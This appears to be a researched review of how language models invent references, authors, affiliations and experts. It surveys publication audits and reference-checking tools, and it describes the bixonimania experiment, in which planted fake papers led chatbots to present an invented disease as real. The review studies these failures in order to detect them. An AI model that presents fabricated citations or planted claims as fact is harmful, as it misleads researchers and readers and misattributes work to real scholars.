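For arXiv, the researchers also examined the authors named in unmatched references. They kept only full first and last names and searched Semantic Scholar for papers under each one. They counted a name as a real researcher's if at least one of those papers was close in subject to the citing paper, as judged by a program that compares titles and abstracts. For comparison, they repeated the search with real references from papers of the same month, subfield and reference-list length.

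Some unmatched references are ordinary errors, which would blur the comparison, so the researchers weighted each one by its chance of being a hallucination:

chance of hallucination = excess rate / (excess rate + baseline unmatched rate)

If 0.2% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.5% have none now, the excess is 0.3 percentage points, so an unmatched reference now has a 60% chance of being a hallucination. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how hallucinated references differ from real ones.

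Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher. This is the best large-scale evidence that invented authors have entered reference lists, but it doesn't give the share of authors who are invented, because names in real references sometimes fail to match and an invented name can match by accident. For example, if a model makes up a "Wei Zhang" who works on neural networks, the name will match several real researchers in that field.

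The names that did match belonged to prominent researchers, who had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in the comparison group. Since the cited works don't exist, these researchers are misattributed authors. Their prominence fits Algaba and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 disproportionately references highly cited work. Real references in the same papers also leaned towards productive and highly cited authors, so the false references may be the visible part of a wider shift in who receives credit.

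Common names could account for some of the difference. If two people called Wei Zhang work in the same subfield, the method counts them as one very productive researcher. If models also favor common names, the authors they cite will look more prominent than they are. Making the subject test stricter or looser didn't change the results, but neither change separates people with the same name who work on the same topic.

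The matched names were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points. The paper reports this as a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to about 91%. A program guessed gender from the names, and the paper describes this evidence as suggestive.

In many fields, the head of the laboratory is listed last, so the last author usually has a longer record than the first. That pattern was also 12 percentage points weaker in hallucinated references. Zhong and colleagues found that models recall last authors no better than those in the middle. A model would produce this weaker pattern if it had learned who works on a topic but not who leads each group. The hallucinated references listed smaller teams too, and Naser found slightly shorter author lists.

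Papers with hallucinated references tended to come from small teams and less experienced authors. Before 2023, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers than the comparison group on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025, most of the gap had closed. Inexperienced authors may be less able to spot a false name, or they may use language models more, and the data don't separate the two explanations.

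### What moderators and journals remove

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the site, and don't normally review its reference list. They still stop some false references, because weak manuscripts tend to have more of them. In a set of 30,981 rejected submissions, the rate reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate among accepted papers. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation.

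Journals removed even fewer hallucinated references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. This figure is not an overall pass rate for peer review, because it covers only accepted papers and would miss any preprints that journals rejected because of their references.

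The most cited tenth of biomedical journals had markedly fewer hallucinated references, and the least cited tenth had markedly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Real papers with the wrong authors

An audit that checks only titles would accept ChatGPT's QSYM answer, because its title was correct. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* treats references with real titles but false details as a relatively minor problem. Audits that also check author names suggest that such references are a substantial part of the problem of hallucinated references.

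Russinovich and colleagues checked the references in accepted papers at three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and at USENIX Security. They counted references with substantially false author lists as hallucinated, but ignored wrong years or venues and small variations in names. Usually, fewer than 1% of references failed the check. But in 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some had five or more, and a few of the affected papers had won awards. Several conferences had higher rates after ChatGPT's release than before, which is further evidence that these are not only old errors.

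Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, did much more of the checking by hand. They took 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 and matched 39,620 of them to records in the ACM's digital library. After removing false matches, they had 828 references whose authors disagreed with the record, and two people sorted these by cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | References |
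|---|---|
| The library's data were wrong but the paper's PDF was correct | 229 |
| Error in the author list | 225 |
| Acceptable variation in format | 188 |
| Reports that people cite in many different ways | 150 |
| Other typing errors | 22 |
| Unusual wording for "et al." | 14 |

Most of the 225 real errors were omissions. One reference, for example, leaves out two of a paper's six authors from the middle of the list. A person or a model could have made that mistake, so the researchers counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained details they could show to be false. They applied this test to the 225 references and to another 239 whose titles had no match. Only 30 of the 464 met the test, and they appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

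Of the 30 references, 13 cited works that don't exist. The other 17 each had a real title but at least some false authors, and in ten of them all the authors were false. One reference gives the correct title, venue and DOI for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but names David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox as its authors. All three are prominent in computing education, but none wrote the paper. Denny and colleagues suspect that scholars named in this way usually don't know about it.

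The split of 17 to 13 probably overstates how common such hybrids are, because the researchers compared authors for every reference they could match to the ACM's library but looked for missing works only among references that appeared to cite a computing-education venue. Even so, checking titles alone would have missed more than half of the hallucinated references they found.

### One hundred references from NeurIPS

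The most closely studied collection of false references comes from Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero. After reporting 50 hallucinated references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, they scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Their program flagged references it could not find online, and people then checked them. The company says it found hundreds of hallucinated references and published 100 of them, from 53 papers.

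The names in the published list are varied. One reference has the correct title, "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", but only one of its three surnames belongs to a real author of that paper. Five entries have obvious placeholders, including "John Doe and Jane Smith" and "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others name famous people. One credits Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, with a paper on "neural surgery", and another credits the economist Claudia Goldin with an article. Neither work exists. Several more entries have the correct authors but a false title.

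Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most prominent fault:

| Category | References | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | No part matches a real work |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Real and false details together |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working identifier that leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | Unfilled template text |
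| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible title that doesn't exist |

Ansari concludes that models mostly invent references instead of corrupting real ones. Naser's experiment suggested the opposite, since only 6% of its supposed hallucinations had no detectable resemblance to an indexed work. The two results are hard to compare, partly because GPTZero's program looks for references that don't appear online, so it probably catches a completely invented paper more often than a real one with a single false coauthor. GPTZero also chose which 100 references to publish.

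Some of the 66 may have started as real references. Ansari describes one as total fabrication. It credits Mehdi Azabou, Micah Weber, Wenlin Ma and others with a paper called "Mineclip". The authors who cited it told GPTZero afterwards that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper whose first author is Azabou, so the reference was a badly corrupted version of a real one with at least one correct author.

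Ansari coded all the references alone, over three days, so nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed. Ansari also presents as a critical finding that every reference combined two kinds of fault, but the procedure more or less guaranteed this result by assigning each reference a primary and a secondary category. The figures of 66 and 27 describe GPTZero's list reasonably well but are a weak basis for estimating proportions elsewhere.

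### References copied from earlier papers

A false reference can come from an earlier paper. Ansari traces one of the 100, a non-existent 2022 paper credited to Z. Zhu and five others, to the first version of an earlier preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from that preprint and repeated it, and calls this "contamination inheritance".

The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA (near-field light bundle adjustment) and appear to be versions of the same paper, so its authors probably kept the entry from their own draft. This case is therefore poor evidence that models repeat false references from their training data, though they may well do so.

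People can spread false references by copying them. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of language-processing conferences, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe warn that some of the errors they found may come from secondary sources, so not all of them show that an author used a language model. Tay reports that in the GhostCite project's survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% said they pasted formatted references without checking them.

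A false reference is easier to copy once it has a database entry. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a steep rise since 2024 in such entries that match no real publication. The audit counts a reference as real if three papers repeat it, so its estimate leaves out the most widely copied false references.

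*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* describes one reference whose title appears in no journal or conference, but does appear on ResearchGate as the title of an unfinished paper with empty figures. Someone uploaded that paper on the day of the submission deadline for the conference where it was cited, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began studying false references after nearly publishing one. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking all the references. A journal editor still found a false one that the chatbot had added.

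Topaz's team then audited 2.47 million articles from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes the method. The articles contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number the National Library of Medicine gives to each article it indexes. An automated system searched for these references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team recorded an error if a reference described a real publication but had the wrong identifier, and a fabrication if none of the databases had the work.

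The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles. In 2023, about one article in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, and 91% of the affected articles had only one or two fabricated references. That pattern fits Topaz's own experience better than it fits wholesale fraud, but the audit could not determine causes. The team also mentions paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers.

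The audit did not count how many of the author names in the 4,046 fabricated references belong to real people, but Topaz told 林 that the references typically name well-known researchers. In the worst article, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were false, and all 18 named real experts in the article's narrow surgical field.

The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, both in biomedical papers and on arXiv. Topaz attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually spends between submission and publication, but this doesn't explain the delay on arXiv, where preprints appear without waiting for a journal. A better explanation may be that chatbots with search and automated research assistants came into use around then and began supplying references routinely, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests.

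People checked a sample of 500 of the system's results and found about 91% correct, but the team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, told Retraction Watch that the team had left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

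### Why the rates differ

The audits report rates from well under 1% to about 5%, but they measure different things.

| Audit | Papers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | arXiv, August 2025 | Title not found, above the 2022 baseline | 0.39% of references |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Missing work or substantially false author list | About 5% of papers have two or more |
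| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four computing conferences, 2025 | More than half of the authors false | 4.2% of papers have one or more |
| Denny and colleagues | Largest computing-education conference in the audit, 2026 | Details shown to be false by hand | 2.3% of papers have one or more |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | Published examples, checked by hand | 1.1% of papers have one or more |
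| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, early 2026 | Work not found, among references with a PubMed identifier | 0.36% of papers have one or more |

The share of references that are false is smaller than the share of papers that contain a false reference. If 100 papers have 50 references each and 10 of the 5,000 references are false, the rate is 0.2% of references. If those 10 are in different papers, 10% of papers are affected, but if they are all in one paper, only 1% are. Averages over several years also hide recent growth. GhostCite found invalid references in 1.07% of papers from AI and security conferences, but Tay notes that this figure covers 2020 to 2025 and that the rate rose by 80.9% in the last year.

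Estimates differ even for the same conference. At NeurIPS in 2025, Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely hallucinations in about one paper in twenty, while GPTZero's examples come from about one in ninety. GPTZero published only part of what it found, so its figure is a minimum. The higher figure covers author lists more fully, but it counts likely hallucinations, so it could include some false alarms.

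False alarms can be very common when software checks references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references in surveys of AI research that a program had failed to verify. Only 5.1% were pure hallucinations, and 78.5% were real papers whose details the software had garbled while extracting text from PDFs. Denny and colleagues similarly found that the most common reason for an author mismatch was a fault in the library's own data.

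The two audits of PubMed Central differ much more. The *Lancet* audit found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. The August 2025 rate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* implies well over 1,000 per 10,000, more than twenty times as many. Most of the difference probably arises because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a false reference could enter that audit only if a person or matching program had attached another paper's identifier to it. Most false references are probably among the 28.5 million without an identifier, so the *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum.

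None of these audits measures how many author names in the published literature are false. The two largest look for cited works that cannot be found, and the audits that compare author lists cover only parts of computer science. This limitation will matter more as models improve. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* reports that ChatGPT 5 never invented a whole reference, even when researchers tried to make it do so, but the references it wrote consistently had wrong authors. If other models develop in the same way, an audit that matches only titles could show steady improvement while false author lists continue to accumulate.

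## Evidence on invented affiliations, organisations and experts

References rarely include affiliations, so even the largest audits of reference lists cannot count invented affiliations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* treats citations as the easiest place to measure a problem that probably affects every kind of knowledge work. The evidence on affiliations and quoted experts comes from experiments that ask models to recommend scholars, and from individual cases that journalists and researchers have documented.

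### Asking a model to recommend a scholar

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight language models to recommend physicists, and checked the names against OpenAlex and the American Physical Society's publication records. Most of the names belonged to real scientists, but accuracy fell when a request specified a field, a period or a career stage.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up? II*, put similar requests to 22 models twice a day for a month. They scored each answer as follows:

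factuality = names that match a scientist in the APS records / different names in the answer

An answer with ten different names, eight of which are in the records, scores 80%. An invented name counts as real if any physicist in the records shares it, which inflates the score. The researchers also left out answers that mixed real names with placeholders, and including them would probably have lowered the scores. But a real physicist who has never published in an APS journal may count as invented.

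Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the only ones the study classed as proprietary, named real people more often than the open models but were less likely to return a usable list. Models that reason before answering also named real people more often and refused more requests. Size made little difference, and some of the smallest models did about as well as the largest.

Gemini's factuality was already high, so web search raised it only slightly. Search seemed to help much more when models had to list an obscure paper's authors. That task has only one correct answer, whereas a model that may recommend any physicist can choose famous ones.

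Narrower requests had worse results. Factuality was lowest for requests for 100 leading physicists who were all women, but stayed high for requests for 100 men. Physics has far fewer women than men, so the models may have run out of real women to name and begun inventing them, as other models seem to have done when asked to keep naming people in one profession. They may also have named real women from other sciences, whom the APS records would not cover.

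One group of requests asked for physicists who resembled a fictional character or someone outside academia, so it had no sensible answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused these requests more often with web search than without, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

Experiments on reference lists have found very few placeholder names, but asking models to name people seems to produce some. In *Remembering Unequally*, which asked models for scholars' coauthors, one answer gave "Smith/Jane M." Another model recommended searching Google Scholar, then offered a "hypothetical" example of five coauthors, including "Darrell J. Wastgård" and "Urszula Gawlik-Dowaniak". It told the user to verify them, but a hurried reader or a program that extracts names from answers could easily miss that warning.

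### Checking the employer

A third audit comes closer to testing affiliations. *Whose Name Comes Up? III* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) asked 43 models to recommend professors in six disciplines, from biology to sociology. The prompt requested each person's position, employer and research areas, the reason for recommending them and a web address. The study used 2,160 versions of the prompt and ran each ten times on every model, for a total of 928,800 queries. About 86% of the answers were usable.

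They looked for each name among 6.7 million scholars listed in Semantic Scholar. If a name matched, they also checked whether that person worked in the requested field, was at the requested career stage and had their main affiliation in the country mentioned in the prompt.

These further scores leave out names with no match, so a model can score highly on them even if it invents many people. Suppose a model recommends ten professors and eight of the names match someone. If six of those eight work in the right field and four in the right country, the model scores 80% for names, 75% for field and 50% for country. Only four of the ten recommendations, or 40%, are real people in the right country.

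The country check compares the country in the scholar's record with the country in the prompt. It doesn't use the employer that the model gave. If a prompt mentions Germany and the model places a real Heidelberg professor at an invented institute in Munich, the answer passes.

The prompt also places the user, not the professor, in that country. For example, a user described as a PhD student in Ecuador seeking an advisor asks for professors in a given field without saying where they should work. Recommending someone in Spain would be reasonable, but it counts against the model's factuality. Compared with prompts set in Germany, the country score was about 30 percentage points lower for prompts set in Ecuador and about 18 points higher for those set in Japan. These differences probably have more to do with which countries' scholars the models know than with false affiliations.

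The share of matched people who worked in the right field also fell as lists got longer. Compared with requests for a single professor, it was about 30 percentage points lower in lists of five and 42 points lower in lists of ten. The models may have named real people from other fields when they had no more specialists to name. They may also have invented names that matched real scholars by chance, which is quite likely with 6.7 million scholars to match against. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suspect that bibliographic databases merge different researchers with the same romanized Asian name, and that this may have affected the results for Japan.

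Asking for a publication as well as a name would help distinguish scholars who share a name. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) does this with a prompt for exactly 50 real scholars in a field and a famous paper by each. But the fixed quota could also lead a model to invent people.

The audits suggest that models usually recommend real people when the request is open-ended, but do worse when it is narrow or the list is long. The audits do not provide an error rate for affiliations, although the answers in Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' audit contain most of the information needed to calculate one. This would require comparing each stated employer with the scholar's record and separating false employers from outdated ones, since academics move between universities.

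### When there is no database of experts

Journalists also quote doctors, advisers and other people who may never have published a paper. It is harder to check whether a model has invented one of these people because no database covers them all.

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how few of the names in AI answers a partial list can match. Żatuchin asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in Ireland, Poland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. The study did not test whether the models invented people, but it compared their answers with a list of 939 professionals found through LinkedIn. A separate program classified 1,876 of the names in the answers as referring to individuals, and only 128 of these (6.8%) were on the list.

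Counting the other 93% as inventions would be a serious error, because the list covered only a small part of each profession. The matching program also could not recognize names that began with an accented capital letter, so it missed a car salesperson whom the models had named in 19 separate answers. When Żatuchin tested the program on the names in the list itself, it missed 14% of them, including all 67 Dutch names with a lower-case particle such as "van".

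### What individual cases can show

There is no reliable error rate, so the best evidence that invented experts and institutions reach the public comes from individual cases. A well-documented case can show that the error happened, who failed to notice it and where the false information spread.

A single reported case can't establish how often models invent experts. Whether a model invented an expert in one of every ten articles it helped to write or one in ten thousand, somebody would eventually catch and report a case, and the two reports could look identical. Reported cases are also untypical, because an absurd job title attracts more attention than a plausible one, and readers look harder at an article once they have found another mistake in it.

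### A professor of leisure studies

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement called "Heat Index", which included a reading list that credited real novelists with imaginary books. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) gives the example of *Tidewater*, supposedly by Isabel Allende.

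The fake books led people to examine the rest of the supplement. An article on America's "growing hammock culture" quoted a "Dr. Jennifer Campos", described as a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado. The A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop* calls her a made-up expert. Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List* reports that the journalist Joshua Friedman could not find her or the quote. Friedman also questioned a quote attributed to a real writer on living in vans, supposedly from a 2023 magazine interview.

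Other readers found several more experts and professors they could not trace. IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* notes that these people might exist but have little online presence. That is more plausible for a local guide or shop owner than for a university professor, who would normally have a staff page or some publications.

There is good evidence that a model was involved. Fortune (2025) reports that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI for research without checking its output. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* reports that King Features, the Hearst company that supplied the supplement, said its freelancer had used AI in developing the stories without disclosing it. These statements make a model the likely source of "Jennifer Campos", but they concern the supplement in general and don't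 link her to a particular chatbot answer.

Two major newspapers then published the syndicated supplement with the errors in it. The *Sun-Times* did not usually review such supplements, because they came from another publisher. Each organisation could assume that another had checked the content.

### Why the institutions tend to be real

The University of Colorado and the Max Planck Society, the supposed employer of "Elara Voss", are real institutions. In both cases, the person and their link to the institution are invented.

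This is to be expected if models make more errors about rarely mentioned facts, because a large university's name appears far more often than the names of people in one of its departments. False links to real institutions should therefore be more common than invented institutions, at least when the output is meant to sound realistic. Two cases are far too few to test this prediction, but if it is correct, looking up the institution will catch few false affiliations.

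### A university invented on purpose

The best-known invented university in this literature was made up by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, not by a language model. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team invented an eye condition called *bixonimania*, supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to show students how information gets into language models. The team published two blog posts about the condition and uploaded two papers to a preprint server.

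The lead author was "Lazljiv Izgubljenovic", whose name roughly means "lying loser". *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* gives the author's employer as "Asteria Horizon University", an imaginary university in an imaginary city. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the university was necessary because systems rank universities highly as sources of information, and the researcher was necessary because a person at a credible institution carries more weight than a company.

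The papers also contained obvious warnings. One stated that the entire paper, including its 50 patients, was made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* also mentions the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

By April 2024, chatbots were presenting the invented disease bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing" and relatively rare, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of these answers came from direct questions about bixonimania, which encourage a model to treat it as real, and others came from questions about discolored eyelids. In Osmanovic Thunström's tests, chatbots suggested the condition only after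 ruling out more common ones, such as allergies and conjunctivitis.

People made up the author and university on the bixonimania papers, and models repeated a false claim from the papers, so this is not an example of a model inventing an affiliation. The answers that Smithsonian magazine quotes mention the disease but not the author or the university. The experiment does show that chatbots used the papers even though neither the author nor the university could be traced.

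The case doesn't show that the invented university helped the disease spread. Osmanovic Thunström expected it to help, but testing this would require a comparison with similar papers by authors who gave no affiliation. The disease might have spread just as easily without one, since the chatbots may have relied on the blog posts, or the lack of any other information about the word may have been enough.

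It is also unclear how the chatbots picked up the papers. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But a few weeks is a very short time for new text to enter a training set and then a released model. Copilot is part of a search engine, so it could have found the papers online when someone asked. Search seems the more likely explanation for the earliest answers, although training may have contributed to later ones.

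The preprints also misled researchers. At least one article in a peer-reviewed journal cited them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the models more likely to treat the disease as credible. The preprint server has since removed both preprints, but an article that cites them can still circulate.

### Real scientists on papers they did not write

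Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar notification that a paper he had not written had appeared under his name. The paper, "Intelligence Systems Supporting Sustainable Global Development", was published in the *American International Journal of Research and Innovation* and covered a subject close to his own. Asaf (2026) describes the case in *“AI Slop” Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names*, an investigation for Times Higher Education.

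Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address. The company replied that the article was gone, but it was still online under another person's name. Two days later, it was listed under a third name.

Said then found two more journals with similar graphics and the same editor-in-chief and board. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford, and Michael I. Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) also names Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, and describes a paper that lists several famous researchers together. Several of the academics named in the journals told Times Higher Education that they had not written the papers or agreed to the use of their names.

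These people are misattributed authors, but the evidence points to impersonation rather than hallucination. The fame of the names doesn't settle the question, because language models also tend to credit work to prominent researchers. The changes to Said's paper are much stronger evidence. A model might put the wrong name on a paper when writing it, but after the complaint somebody chose to replace Said's name and keep the text online, even if they used software to make the change.

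The dates also suggest deliberate deception. All three journals registered their web addresses in 2026, yet their archives contain papers that are supposedly several years old. The journals advertise publication fees from $10 to $200, depending on the journal and on the number and nationality of the authors. Famous names could attract paying customers, and Said worries that a new PhD student who sees his name might think it acceptable to submit a paper.

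A model probably wrote the articles. Said judged from the paper's empty text and its references that it was AI-generated, which is an expert's impression rather than a test. Even if a model wrote the text, that would not mean it chose the byline, as with the article falsely attributed to Spinellis.

The distinction matters when counting or preventing errors. Even if a model always gave correct author lists, a publisher could still add Fei-Fei Li's name to a paper. Checking names and employers would not prevent this either, because Li is a real person who works at Stanford. The false claim is that she wrote the paper, and the most direct way to check that is to ask her.

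## Tests of checking names against scholarly records

A false author in a reference is usually easier to expose than a false byline, because the cited paper should have a public record listing its authors. A person can find that record and compare the names in a few minutes, and several research groups have built programs that do this for whole reference lists.

### Checking one reference

*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) examines a reference from a real manuscript that cites "Atom3d: Tasks on molecules in three dimensions" as a 2021 NeurIPS paper. The reference lists ten authors, starting with Raphael Townshend and ending with Ron Dror. They include John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

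A program starts by *parsing* the reference, or splitting it into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier. Parsing mistakes later look like errors in the citation itself. Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found in *Source or It Didn't Happen* that fixed rules extracted authors from PDFs with 85.6% accuracy, and that having a language model re-read the text raised this to 98.2%.

Next, the program follows any DOI, arXiv number or web address in the reference. The ATOM3D reference has none, but this step exposes another reference that Tong and colleagues examined. That reference credits a survey of language models to Chen Zhu and others, but the arXiv number it gives leads to a study of web search by different people.

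The program then searches for the title. For ATOM3D, it finds a 2020 arXiv paper with 13 authors. Only a record of the paper itself counts, because a web page can repeat a false reference. Tay describes a non-existent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Tay asked ChatGPT to find the paper, ChatGPT said it existed and pointed to a page from a journal that had cited it.

Before comparing names, the program *normalizes* them by removing differences in capitals, punctuation, accents and word order, so that "Ron O Dror" and "Dror, R. O." count as the same person. It then aligns the two lists. Townshend, Dror and Stephan Eismann appear on both. The other seven cited names, including Jumper's, are not on the record, and ten of the real authors are missing from the reference. Thus 17 of the 20 different names appear on only one list, which is an error rate of 85% by the measure that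 Zhong and colleagues used.

The last step is to classify the mismatch. The title is correct, and the later year and venue could describe a later version of the 2020 paper. A later version would not explain seven false names, so this is a real work with a corrupted author list, and the names need correcting. If no record had matched the title, the reference would be classified as unmatched, and someone would have to find out which paper the writer meant, if any.

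The steps are simple, but three other automated checks using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted this reference. One check's output attributed the difference to shortened or inconsistent records.

### Every field against the same record

A checker that confirms each field separately will accept references assembled from parts of different papers. The NeurIPS reference that credits DeepFM to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba has a real title, and Kingma and Ba have written another paper together, so a checker would have to consult DeepFM's own record to find that they did not write DeepFM.

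Combining the fields into one score can hide the same kind of error. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a checker that finds the closest paper in Semantic Scholar and calculates:

score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

The program scores each match from 0 to 100 and counts a total of at least 80 as "verified". The author match is the percentage of cited surnames that appear on the record. If the program can't extract the authors or the journal from the reference, it uses the title's score instead.

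ChatGPT's QSYM answer had the right title, the right venue and three correct surnames out of five. If the checker found the right record, the answer would score 60 + 15 + 15 = 90 and pass. The ATOM3D reference would also pass, with 82.5, if its venue matched. Leaving out real authors does not lower the score.

The checker flagged 94 of the 100 false references that GPTZero published from NeurIPS, 28 of them only as "partial" matches. Names were the best clue. Of the 47 references that it rated most suspicious and whose authors it could extract, 45 had an author-match score below 30, while many of the false titles closely resembled real ones. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving author matches more weight. They tested no real references, so they could not measure how often the checker wrongly flags them.

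### CiteAudit's test

*CiteAudit* provides a larger test, with 9,442 real and false references. Its researchers define four kinds of author error: added names, deleted names, altered names (for example, given name and surname swapped) and wholly invented lists. They changed real references to make 1,000 with these errors, 1,000 with false titles and 500 with a false venue, year or identifier, then mixed them with 3,586 real references. A second set contains 467 false and 2,889 real references collected from manuscripts.

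They compared their own program, which searches the web and scholarly databases, with GPTZero and several language models:

| System | Constructed set: false references caught | Constructed set: real references flagged | Manuscripts: false references caught | Manuscripts: real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's program | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
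| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

The researchers argue that the constructed errors are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both sets. But GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the real references in one set and 47% in the other, and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none in the first and almost half in the second. The constructed set is therefore a poor guide to how often a checker will flag real references as false.

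The results are not split by type of error, but CiteAudit's program missed only 72 false references in the constructed set, so it must have caught at least 928 of the 1,000 with author errors. That is better than expected from its instructions, under which it should accept a shortened author list if the remaining surnames agree. A reference with a deleted author would normally meet that condition.

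The program's performance also depends on the language model it uses. When Tong and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna and reran the program on the manuscript set, it caught 77% of the false references instead of 95%. Their own program, CiteAnchor, caught 81% with the same model and had fewer than half as many false alarms.

Tong and colleagues also tried to trace the real work behind 423 of the false references in the manuscript set. They found it for 252, and in 185 of those (73%), only the authors were wrong. Their method favors this result, because a reference with a badly garbled title is hard to trace. But those 185 references still make up 44% of all 423.

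### Other checkers with published tests

Li and colleagues built CiteTracer, which classifies references as real, hallucinated or "potential". The last class is for cases that a program cannot safely settle, such as "Kate" for "Katherine". In a test with 2,450 constructed references, CiteTracer identified the authors as the problem in 99% of the 198 references with author errors, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5 and 55% for Claude Opus 4.7. CiteTracer wrongly classified 3.3% of the real references as hallucinated when given them as structured text, and 6.8% when it had to extract them from PDFs.

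It also classified 796 of 807 false references from ICLR submissions as hallucinated and the other 11 as "potential". This is a high detection rate, but the test does not measure false alarms because the set contained no real references.

*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes references with some wrong details from references to papers that don't exist. Its program classified physics references with 88.9% accuracy. It runs an extra check when an identifier leads to a real paper with a different title, as in the Chen Zhu example.

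More searching does not always help. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) let GPT-5.1 make up to five database lookups for each reference. It caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. In a two-step design, a rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This caught 99% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit on performance because they developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

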